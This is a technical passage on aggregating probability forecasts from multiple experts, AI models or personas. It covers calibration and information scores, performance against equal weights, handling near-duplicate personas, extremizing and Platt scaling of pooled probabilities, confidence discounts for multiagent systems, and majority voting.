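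The percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, and the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With p₁ to p₄ for these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ for the actual shares over M seed questions, the analyst calculates

$$2M\sum_{l=1}^{4} s_l \ln\frac{s_l}{p_l}$$

The *calibration score* is the probability that an expert whose percentiles are right would get a value at least this large by chance. The analyst looks up this p-value in the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero is strong evidence that the expert's percentiles are wrong.

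The *information score* measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with a flat one. If the expert gives probability pₗ to interval l, and that interval covers a share rₗ of the question's range, the score for that question is the sum of pₗ ln(pₗ/rₗ) over the intervals. The analyst then averages the scores over the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. In the table, three invented experts answer ten seed questions about percentages between 0 and 100.

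| True values in the four intervals | Typical percentiles | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 40, 50, 60 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 45, 50, 55 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.3% |

The third expert gives the narrowest ranges but receives almost no weight, because six of the ten true values fell outside them. The calibration score dominates the product because it can vary by several orders of magnitude, while information scores in past studies ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81.

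The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as a candidate and keeps the one that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information. The cutoff can exclude many experts. Of 322 experts in studies from before 2006, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05, and Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate.

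Using a p-value as a weight can give experts with similar answers very different weights. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, two experts give the same answers to ten questions except for four medians. The first expert scores 0.83. The second gets those four medians exactly right but scores only 0.39, because a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it. Hanea and Nane therefore warn against reading much into differences between good scores, but the formula still gives the first expert about twice the weight.

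One variant computes the information score separately for each question, so an expert gets more weight on questions where they give a narrow range. The axioms allow this because the expert's weight is still the same for all outcomes of a question.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Hanea and Nane compared the two kinds of weights in 63 professional studies. The performance-weighted pool was clearly better calibrated in 50.8% of them and the equal-weight pool in 7.9%; in the rest, neither was clearly better. But they scored both pools on the same seed questions they had used to set the performance weights, which favours performance weights.

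A fair test of the weights needs questions that played no part in setting them. The answers to the questions of interest rarely become known, so researchers split the seed questions into a training set and a test set. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several such attempts, which began after Delft University of Technology published its database of studies in 2008. In the most thorough one, a critique from the same year, Robert Clemen questioned whether performance weights have any advantage on new questions, but he used too few studies to settle the matter.

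A set of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 offers some support for both equal and performance weights. Performance weights did better in 32 of the studies when tested on the same questions that set the weights. When 80% of the seed questions set the weights and the other 20% tested them, the performance-weighted pool's calibration score was only about 75% of the equal-weight pool's, but its distributions were about twice as informative. It scored higher on the product of calibration and informativeness in 26 of the 33 studies. If neither method were better, the probability of 26 or more wins would be about 0.001.

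Which weighting is better therefore depends on how much the user values narrow ranges. An equal-weight pool covers everyone's ranges, so it is wide and the true value rarely falls outside it. It is the safer choice for someone who mainly needs well-calibrated error bars, while performance weights suit someone who would accept somewhat worse calibration for a more precise answer.

Testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose three of ten true values fall outside an expert's ranges, one below and two above, giving the expert a calibration score of 0.31. If the test leaves out one of the two questions where the true value was above the range, the expert's score on the remaining nine rises to 0.73. The expert then has more than twice the influence on the question they got wrong.

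Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that the evidence for performance weights comes from estimates of quantities. Measuring how well someone assigns probabilities to events takes many more seed questions, so the researchers looked for signs of a good forecaster that need none. They compared 21 ways of combining forecasts. One data set had 25 claims about whether a published finding would replicate, and two others had 155 and 304 questions about world events.

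The plain average was among the worst methods on at least two of four performance measures in every data set. The best method overall averaged the forecasts and then moved the result towards 0 or 1, but Hanea and colleagues had tuned that step on the same outcomes used to score it. Among the other methods, those that gave more weight to people with narrower ranges did fairly well. Weighting people by their scores on a quiz about statistics and research methods, or by the number of reasons they gave, had no clear benefit. All the differences were small. On the 155 questions, for example, every method had a Brier score of 0.09 or 0.10.

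### What carries over to personas

Seed questions are much easier to use with personas than with people, since a model can answer hundreds of them without getting tired. But the model may have seen the answers in training, in which case the score measures memory instead of judgment. The designer should use questions that were settled after the model's training data ends, and make sure the model can't look up the answers with a search tool.

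Weights fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect good performance on one type of task to transfer to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A persona that did well on questions about inflation may therefore deserve no extra weight on questions about elections.

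Small differences between personas are also hard to measure. Suppose ten personas are all right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. On 20 seed questions, the luckiest of them will get about 85% right on average, and a designer who trusts that score will give it extra weight even though it is no more accurate than the others. Reliably telling a persona that is right 75% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time takes about 1,250 questions, or fewer if the two tend to be wrong on the same ones. A designer can check for this mistake by fitting the weights on half of the questions and testing them on the other half, preferably from a different topic. If the advantage over equal weights disappears, the fitted weights mostly reflected chance.

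Calling a persona an expert in the prompt does not reliably make its answers more accurate, so the label is a poor substitute for seed questions when setting weights. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Principled Personas*, using nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on 37% of the tasks when the persona's speciality matched the question fairly closely. With very narrow specialities, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and better on half as many.

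The stated level of expertise had very little effect on accuracy. Each step from an unrelated field to a related field to the right field raised accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Each step from a broad to a narrow speciality added 0.8 points, and each additional level of education added 0.7.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that giving a persona an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. Depending on the model, such details significantly affected 14% to 59% of the tasks, usually for the worse. Some of those effects are probably due to chance, because the researchers counted the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task. Still, a persona called "Professor Anastasia, expert in economics" could do worse because of its name, so its weight should depend on its record rather than its title.

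### Weights without known answers

Sometimes there are no known answers to score the perspectives on. For multiple-choice questions, *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weights given each model's accuracy, then estimates those accuracies from how often the models agree.

Suppose a question has K options and model i is right with probability xᵢ. Shuffling the options at random makes each wrong label equally likely, with probability (1 − xᵢ)/(K − 1). If the models' errors are independent, a vote for an option multiplies its odds against any other option by xᵢ divided by that probability. Taking logarithms turns the product over all votes into a sum, so the best rule gives each model the weight

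$$w_i = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1-x_i}$$

and picks the option with the largest total. With two options, the weight is the log-odds of the model's accuracy. If all models are equally accurate, the rule is a majority vote.

The number of options can change the decision. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time chooses A, while three models that are each right 60% of the time choose B. On a yes/no question, A wins by 2.20 to 1.22. With four options, B wins by 4.51 to 3.30, because three models are less likely to make the same mistake when there are several wrong answers.

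The formula also implies that a persona's stated field should barely affect its weight. An expert persona in the right field is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than one in an unrelated field. At an accuracy of about 70% on yes/no questions, that difference would justify only about 2% more weight.

Agreement reveals accuracy because independent models agree more often when they are more accurate. On yes/no questions, if aᵢⱼ is the share of questions on which models i and j agree, then

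$$2a_{ij}-1 = (2x_i-1)(2x_j-1)$$

Suppose three models answer two-option questions, make independent errors, and are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. The first and second agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which equals (2x₁ − 1)², where x₁ is the first model's accuracy. If the models do better than chance, x₁ must be 0.9. Ai and colleagues extend the idea to more models and options by finding the accuracies that best fit all the pairwise patterns.

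The method was tested on choosing the better of two responses (UltraFeedback), answering exam questions with four options (MMLU), and predicting which mothers would drop out of a health programme run by phone (ARMMAN). The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The group of four models came from different families, and the group of eight included a weaker model from each family.

| Data set | Majority vote, 4 models | Estimated weights, 4 models | Best of the 4 alone | Majority vote, 8 models | Estimated weights, 8 models |
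|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21 | 73.66 | 73.14 | 70.23 | 72.44 |
| MMLU | 89.32 | 90.37 | 91.02 | 87.19 | 88.49 |
| ARMMAN | 85.24 | 85.78 | 85.32 | 84.40 | 85.10 |

The estimated weights beat the majority vote every time, usually by one or two points. On MMLU, though, the best single model did better than any combination. The designer would need some questions with known answers to identify that model.

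Adding four models made the weighted results worse on all three data sets. With the right weights this shouldn't happen, because the rule could give the extra models almost no influence. The likely reason is that models from the same family share errors, which violates the assumption of independence.

For personas of one model, that violation can make the estimates badly wrong. Suppose two personas are copies that always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time, while a third answers independently and is right 80% of the time. The copies agree on every question, and each agrees with the third persona on 56%. The formula would then estimate that the copies are right 100% of the time and the third persona only 56%. The system would follow the copies and be right 60% of the time, although following the third persona alone would make it right 80% of the time. The method is therefore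 better suited to models from different companies than to personas of one model. A few dozen questions with known answers are enough to reveal an error this large.

### Near-copies

Equal weights also give duplicated perspectives too much influence. Suppose a designer writes three cautious personas, an "experienced analyst", a "careful researcher" and a "prudent adviser", that turn out nearly identical. They give an event probabilities of 54%, 55% and 56%, while a bold persona gives it 90%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 64%. If the three cautious personas instead share the weight of one persona, each gets a sixth, the bold persona gets half, and the linear pool rises to 72.5%. With the same change, the logarithmic pool rises from 67% to 77%.

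If every persona gets equal weight, the result depends on how many copies of the cautious persona the designer wrote. With nine copies, the linear pool would fall to 58.5%. If the copies split one persona's weight, their number doesn't affect the result.

Most personas are neither exact copies nor independent. If all four personas' errors are equally large, and the bold persona's errors are independent of the others', the weights that minimize expected squared error depend on how correlated the three cautious personas' errors are. Together, the cautious personas should count as much as their effective number of independent perspectives.

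| Error correlation among the three | Effective number | Their total weight | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 75% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 52% | 72% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 72.5% |

Even when the weight is shared, the bold persona should get less if its past forecasts were worse than those of the cautious personas. The classical model adjusts for past accuracy but not for duplicates. It scores each expert separately, so three identical experts would together get three times the weight of one.

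The designer can find duplicates by comparing the personas' errors on questions with known outcomes. Similar answers are weaker evidence of duplication, because two good forecasters will often both be right. To test the whole system quickly, the designer can add a reworded copy of one persona and pool the answers again. If the pooled answer moves noticeably towards that persona, the weights depend on the number of copies.

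### Equal weights in forecasting

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), an influential early test of combining language models' forecasts, gave every forecast equal weight. In late 2023 and early 2024, the study put 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 models, three times each, and took the median of all the answers. The median had an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of the tournament's 925 human forecasters and 0.25 for always answering 50%. The difference between the models and the human forecasters was not significant, but a test with so few questions could have missed a fairly large difference.

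The crowd included two versions of some models. GPT-4 took part with and without web search, PaLM 2 on its own and inside Google's Bard, and Llama-2-70B and Solar-0-70B were variants of one model. The models also shared a bias, with an average forecast of 57% when only 45% of the events happened.

GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd it belonged to. The designers couldn't have known this beforehand, so it doesn't show that they should have given GPT-4 more weight. In an earlier tournament, GPT-4 had not done significantly better than answering 50% every time.

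Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether a model can choose its own weights. They showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and asked them to revise their forecasts. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did better, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

Forecasting systems have improved a lot since then. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with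 exceptional forecasting records.

Choosing which bots to include made a large difference. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, so leaving out the weaker bots improved the score by almost 12 points per question. Some of that gain may come from hindsight, because the ten best bots in the spring season were picked by their results in that same season, which partly reflect luck. Dropping weak personas will probably help less, because personas of one model usually differ much less in accuracy than bots from different developers.

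## Making the combined probability calibrated

Better weights alone can't make an average calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved this for calibrated forecasters. If their forecasts sometimes differ, any fixed-weight average that gives weight to at least two of the differing forecasts is uncalibrated. It is also underconfident, because its forecasts lie too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of the event.

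### Two documents that are each right 80% of the time

The smallest example has two personas and an event that happens half the time. Each persona reads a separate document that points to the right answer 80% of the time, and the documents' errors are independent. A persona reports 0.8 if its document points to "yes" and 0.2 if it points to "no", so both personas are calibrated.

| Reports | Share of questions | Average | How often the event happens |
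|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 94% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 32% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 6% |

The 94% comes from multiplying the odds, as in the section on private information. The logarithmic pool returns the same three numbers as the average, so it is just as uncalibrated.

Averaging still helps. Each persona alone has an expected Brier score of 0.160, the average has 0.131, and a calibrated pool would have 0.118, so averaging achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement.

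### Why it happens

A proof along the lines of Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, takes only a few steps. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let Xᵢ be the forecasts, and let A be their weighted average. E[…] stands for the average over many questions. A calibrated forecast X satisfies E[YX] = E[X²], because on the questions where the forecast is x, Y averages x. If A were calibrated, E[YA] would equal E[A²]. But

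$$E[YA] = \sum_i w_i E[YX_i] = \sum_i w_i E[X_i^2] = E[A^2] + D$$

where D is the members' average squared distance from A. This is the same quantity that measures the benefit of averaging under the Brier score. It is positive whenever the forecasts sometimes differ, so A can't be calibrated.

The equation also gives the direction and size of the error. If V is the variance of A across questions, the best straight-line correction multiplies the distance between A and the base rate by

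$$1 + \frac{D}{V}$$

which is always above 1. In the example, D is 0.0288 and V is 0.0612, so the factor is 1.47. An average of 0.8 is 0.3 above the base rate, and 1.47 times 0.3 is 0.44, which brings the forecast to 0.94.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) describes a second sense in which the average is underconfident. The average varies less from question to question than the most variable individual forecast, but a forecast that used all the forecasters' information would vary at least as much as that individual forecast.

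### Ranges, medians and other kinds of average

Hora had found the same problem in 2004 for forecasts of quantities, where each expert gives a probability density. Averaging two different calibrated densities never produces a calibrated one. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to any number of forecasts and showed that the pooled ranges are too wide.

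We can check a forecaster's calibration by recording, for each past question, the probability they gave to values at or below the true one. If the forecaster is calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The linear pool's probability is the weighted average of its members' probabilities, so when calibrated members sometimes differ, its variance is below 1/12. The true value therefore falls near the middle of the pooled distribution too often.

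Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three calibrated forecasters who shared one piece of information and each had another of their own. The forecasters' variances were between 0.081 and 0.086, and the linear pool's was 0.066. Even so, the pool's log score was 1.92, better than the best forecaster's 1.99.

Switching to a median or a trimmed mean doesn't solve the problem. Satopää considers every rule whose output lies strictly between the lowest and highest reports whenever the reports differ. This includes nearly all common averages, even the average of log-odds. If the forecasters are calibrated and can distinguish only finitely many situations, no such rule can both be calibrated and make full use of the reports.

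The argument starts from the best possible rule, which always returns the event's true frequency given the reports. Each calibrated report is an average of that rule's answers over the situations the forecaster can't tell apart. In the situations where the best rule gives its highest answer, no report can be higher than that answer. If the best rule's answer had to lie strictly between differing reports, all the reports in those situations would have to equal it. Repeating this step for each lower answer in turn shows that the reports could never differ.

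This result need not hold for a rule that can return the lowest or highest report. In Satopää's example, two forecasters predict whether a die shows an even number. One learns only whether it shows 1, and reports 0 if it does and 0.6 if it doesn't. The other learns only whether it shows 6, and reports 1 if it does and 0.4 if it doesn't. The best rule returns the report of whichever forecaster is certain, or 0.5 if neither is.

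### Calibration conflicts with unanimity preservation

A calibrated rule for the two documents has to turn a unanimous 0.8 into 0.94, so it violates unanimity preservation. If both personas had read the same document, they would always agree and be right 80% of the time, so a calibrated rule would have to return 0.8. Both reports are 0.8 in either case, so no formula that uses only the reports can be calibrated in both.

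Past disagreement provides some of the missing information. Suppose the two personas read the same document for some questions and different documents for others, and the designer doesn't know which questions are which.

| Questions with the same document | Reports differ on | A unanimous 0.8 is right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 80% of the time |
| Half | 16% | 86% of the time |
| None | 32% | 94% of the time |

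The more often calibrated personas have disagreed in the past, the more informative their agreement is, because personas that never disagree probably rely on the same evidence.

The reasoning fails if the disagreement is noise. Ten samples from one prompt can differ because of random word choices even though they all use the same information. Satopää points out that averaging removes noise well, and that rules which treat all variation as information fit the errors. In the classic example of successful averaging, 787 people at a country fair in 1906 looked at the same ox and guessed its weight. Their mean guess was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

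Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, turn the role of overlap into a formula. Their model treats the evidence as a large collection of small positive and negative pieces, and the event happens if the total is above zero. Each of N forecasters sees a share δ of the evidence, and any two of them have a share λ of what they see in common. The best rule averages the forecasts on the probit scale, which resembles log-odds but comes from the normal distribution, and then multiplies the average by

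$$\gamma\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\lambda}$$

Here γ has the same form as the effective number of independent perspectives, with overlap in place of error correlation. Suppose ten forecasters each see a tenth of the evidence. With an overlap of 80%, the multiplier is 1.23 and an average of 0.70 becomes 0.74. With an overlap of 20%, the multiplier is 4.2 and the same average becomes 0.99. A bad guess about the overlap can therefore make the combined probability badly miscalibrated.

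Counting shared evidence more than once can improve a combined forecast, because a rule that uses only the reports can't separate shared evidence from private evidence. Suppose two analysts each adjust a growth forecast for one shared source and one private source, and all three sources are independent and equally important. Someone with all three sources would apply each adjustment in full. Averaging the analysts' forecasts applies the shared adjustment in full and each private one at half strength. By Satopää's formula, the best combination with fixed weights gives each analyst's total adjustment a weight of 2/3. This overstates the shared adjustment by a third but applies two thirds of each private one. The mean squared distance from the full-information forecast is a third lower than with averaging.

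### Extremizing

*Extremizing* moves a pooled probability further towards 0 or 1. The usual formula averages the log-odds and multiplies the average's distance from a starting point by a factor a. With logit(p) for the log-odds of p, and b for the base rate or shared prior,

$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \operatorname{logit}(b) + a\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{logit}(p_i) - \operatorname{logit}(b)\right]$$

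Setting a = 1 gives the logarithmic pool, and setting a = n gives the multiplicative pool with a shared prior of b. Values in between suit perspectives that share some of their evidence. For the two separate documents, a = 2 is exactly right.

Many systems extremize by pushing the combined probability away from 0.5, which can move it in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 0.30. The forecasters have evidence for rain, so the combined probability should be higher than 0.30. With a factor of 1.5, extremizing from the base rate gives 0.36, while extremizing from 0.5 gives 0.22.

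The factor can come from past data or from theory. Satopää reports that pushing averages away from 0.5 significantly improved the squared error in the Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of forecasts of world events (Baron et al., 2014; Satopää et al., 2014). However, a factor chosen after seeing the outcomes may not work as well on new questions.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a factor for extremizing the average forecast, or moving it further from the prior, that requires no past outcomes. They let an adversary choose how information is distributed among the experts and asked which rule does best in the worst case. An adversary with too much freedom can scatter the information so that no rule has a better guarantee than following a random expert. They therefore assumed a form of diminishing returns, in which each further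 expert adds less to what the others already know. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, reports that averaging then gives a better guarantee than following a random expert, and that extremizing the average gives another substantial improvement. For large groups the best factor approaches √3, about 1.73.

The theorem is about estimates of quantities, but *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) applied the factor to log-odds and tested it on 899 yes/no questions from Metaculus. All the methods in the table gave recent forecasts more weight. Lower scores are better.

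| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized from 0.5, factor fitted to the same questions (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Extremized from 0.5, theoretical factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Extremized from the base rate of 36%, theoretical factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The theoretical factor did as well as the fitted one without using any outcomes, which is good evidence that the gain isn't just overfitting. The result in the last row relies on hindsight, though, because Sevilla took the base rate from the same questions.

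I wouldn't use the factor of 1.73 for a panel of personas, though, because it would turn a unanimous 0.8 into 0.92 even if all the personas were copies. Neyman replied to Sevilla's post that the factor is only a worst-case optimum, and that groups whose forecasts differ less probably need less extremizing. According to Sevilla, Neyman also thinks that data should ultimately determine the factor.

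### The beta transform

The *beta-transformed linear pool* keeps the ordinary average and passes it through an adjustable curve:

$$P = B_{\alpha,\beta}\left(\sum_i w_i\,p_i\right)$$

B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. With α = β = 1, the curve is a straight line and the rule is the linear pool. When α and β are equal, the curve pushes forecasts away from 0.5 if they are above 1 and toward 0.5 if they are below 1. Unequal values also shift forecasts up or down, which helps if the base rate isn't 0.5.

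For α = β = 3, the curve is 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵, where x is the average. It turns 0.8 into 0.942, leaves 0.5 unchanged and turns 0.2 into 0.058. This almost exactly corrects the two-document example.

Gneiting and Ranjan fit the weights, α and β together, choosing the values with the best log score on past questions. In their simulation, fitting to 500 training questions gave α = 1.49 and β = 1.44. On new questions, the variance that measures calibration was 0.084, compared with 0.066 for the linear pool and an ideal of 0.083. The log score improved from the linear pool's 1.92 to 1.89.

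### Platt scaling

*Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by a slope a and adds an intercept c:

$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = a\,\operatorname{logit}(p) + c$$

The designer fits both numbers by minimizing the log score on past questions. An appendix to *AIA Forecaster* shows that this generalizes extremizing. With c = 0, solving for P gives

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^a} = \frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

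which is the usual formula for extremizing a single probability from 0.5. If p is the logarithmic pool, its log-odds are the average of the members' log-odds, so Platt scaling multiplies that average by a. This is extremized log-odds again.

The intercept makes it possible to extremize from base rates other than 0.5. Rearranging the earlier formula gives a slope of a and an intercept of (1 − a) logit(b), which is 0.69 in the rain example, where a = 1.5 and b = 0.2. A fitted intercept can also correct a bias that all perspectives share, such as the tendency of the models in Schoenegger and colleagues' study to forecast too high. Without an intercept, changing the slope can't move a forecast from one side of 0.5 to the other.

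Base rates often differ between kinds of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a calibration method for ForecastBench, whose questions come from nine sources. The method uses one slope and one intercept for all questions, plus a small correction for each source, with a penalty that keeps the corrections small when there is little data.

That paper also warns about a mistake in its historical calibration test, which left out one forecast at a time but could keep other forecasts of the same question, made on other dates, in the training data. The results may therefore be too optimistic. With personas, the designer should keep all the reports on one question on the same side of the training-test split.

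Multiplying log-odds by a fixed slope is risky even with a good forecasting system. In *AIA Forecaster*, recalibration improved the average of ten forecasts more than any other step applied after averaging. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) multiplied the log-odds of a newer forecaster based on GPT-5.1 by √3, and its Brier score on ForecastBench got 1.68% worse. James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards a common value, improved the score by 0.88%, and averaging ten runs improved it by 6.57%.

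One possible reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues recalibrated the original forecasts, while *AIA Forecaster* recalibrated averages. The theorem does not justify extremizing a single calibrated forecast. The models also differ, and one may be more cautious than the other.

The fixed slope also made related forecasts less consistent. Yuan and colleagues measured how far the probabilities of mutually exclusive options were from summing to one, and this error grew by 28%. For example, extremizing probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 with a factor of √3 gives about 0.33, 0.26 and 0.13, which sum to only 0.72. All three fall because the formula uses 0.5 as the starting point for every option, although one third would make more sense for three options. Raising all three probabilities to the same power and then rescaling them to sum to one avoids this error.

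### When to pull the pool back

The theorem assumes calibrated members. If the members are overconfident, the average may need no correction, or a correction in the opposite direction. The two-document example shows all the possibilities. In its second row, each persona reports 0.94 when its document justifies only 0.8.

| Both personas report | Event happens, separate documents | Event happens, same document |
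|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (calibrated) | 94%: extremize | 80%: leave alone |
| 0.94 (overconfident) | 94%: leave alone | 80%: pull towards 0.5 |

With separate documents, the average of the overconfident personas is perfectly calibrated, because their overconfidence offsets the underconfidence that averaging introduces. Recalibrating each persona first would therefore make the average less calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan use the same effect to explain why linear pools do well in practice, where individual forecasts often have ranges that are too narrow. A designer who recalibrates should do so after pooling and refit the correction whenever personas are added or removed.

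Suppose the prior is even, and the personas' evidence is equally strong, equally correlated and normally distributed for each answer. To account for both effects, the designer should then multiply the average log-odds by m/k, where m is the effective number of independent perspectives and k is how many times too large the personas' log-odds are. The value of m is calculated from the correlation of the personas' evidence given the answer. The designer should extremize the pool if m is larger than k and move it toward even odds if m is smaller.

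Ji's three personas had an effective number of about 1.3, although that figure comes from correlations between errors and only roughly approximates m. If such personas were calibrated, a unanimous 0.8 should become about 0.86. If their log-odds were 1.5 times too large, it should become about 0.77. For personas of one model, m is usually so close to 1 that even moderate overconfidence means the shared probability should move toward 0.5 instead of away from it.

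Past outcomes show which correction is necessary. If events with a pooled forecast near 0.8 happen more often than that and events near 0.2 happen less often, the forecasts should be extremized, or moved away from 0.5. If the opposite happens, they should be moved toward 0.5. Large errors can be detected with few forecasts, since the observed frequency across 100 forecasts at 0.8 has a standard error of only 4 percentage points. Detecting an error of 3 points takes about 700 forecasts at that level.

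### One discount for two agents

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tested what happens when a system adds the log-odds of agents that aren't independent. The test used 30 pairs drawn from 14 open models, six for each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks covered college-level exam questions, yes/no questions about a text, hate speech, and, in two of the five, the stance of a text's author.

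Both agents first answered alone, then read each other's reasoning and answered again. The researchers measured confidence in two ways: from the probabilities the model gave to its own words and by asking the model to rate its confidence. They calibrated each agent's confidence on separate validation questions. An agent's second answer replaced its first only if its confidence had risen by more than a fitted threshold.

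The system then combined the two remaining confidences, using their log-odds ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. When the agents agreed, the combined log-odds were ℓ₁ + ℓ₂. When they disagreed, the system picked the more confident agent's answer and used the difference |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|. Elahi and colleagues compared this with a version that multiplies the result by a single discount w, fitted on validation questions.

The undiscounted confidences were too high even though the inputs had been calibrated. The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases (30 pairs, two confidence measures and two versions of the debate), with a median of 0.65. The table shows the results for the standard debate, with confidence taken from word probabilities. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

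| Benchmark | Calibration error, no discount | With discount | Brier score, no discount | With discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.135 | 0.131 |
| VAST (stance) | 0.127 | 0.060 | 0.217 | 0.203 |
| EZStance (stance) | 0.067 | 0.028 | 0.231 | 0.227 |
| HatEval (hate speech) | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.244 | 0.237 |
| MMLU (college questions) | 0.154 | 0.092 | 0.248 | 0.232 |
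| Average | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.215 | 0.206 |

With self-rated confidence, the average calibration error fell from 0.112 to 0.063. The discount doesn't change which answer the system picks. It also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, because multiplying all log-odds by the same positive number can't reorder them. A system that sends a fixed share of its answers to a human, starting with the least confident, would therefore send the same ones with or without the discount. If the system instead sends every answer below a cutoff such as 80%, the discount can change which ones it sends.

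For two agents that agree, a discount of 0.65 is the same as multiplying their average log-odds by 1.3. This is between the logarithmic pool's factor of 1 and the multiplicative pool's factor of 2. If both agents give a probability of 0.8, the combined probability is 0.86, compared with 0.94 if the system treats them as independent.

Elahi and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to dependence between the agents, but their discount of 0.65 probably corrects other errors too. Adding log-odds assumes that an answer has a 50% chance of being right before its confidence is considered. On BoolQ, most of the models were right about 80% of the time, so a confidence of 0.8 there adds almost no evidence. Keeping second answers only when confidence has risen also favours answers whose confidence rose by chance. A designer should therefore fit a new discount for each system. The study also covers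 only small models, two agents and one exchange.

Reporting one agent's calibrated confidence after the debate is much simpler and had an even lower average calibration error, 0.029, about half that of the discounted combination. But its average Brier score was worse, 0.221 compared with 0.206, because its confidences separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Choosing between these methods by calibration error alone would therefore mean picking the less useful one.

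## Combining yes/no and multiple-choice answers

Averaging and recalibration need probabilities, but many systems collect only choices, such as "yes", "no" or "option C", and count them as votes. A *majority vote* returns the answer that more than half of the perspectives gave. A *plurality vote* returns the most common answer, even if fewer than half gave it.

The best-known use of voting with language models is *self-consistency*, introduced in 2022. The model works through the same question many times, and the system keeps the most common final answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% with one attempt to 74.4% with 40 attempts.

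### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the 18th century. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states his jury theorem for an odd number of equally accurate voters who answer a yes/no question. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

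Suppose three independent voters are each right 80% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine voters, this rises to 98.0%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2% with three voters and 26.7% with nine.

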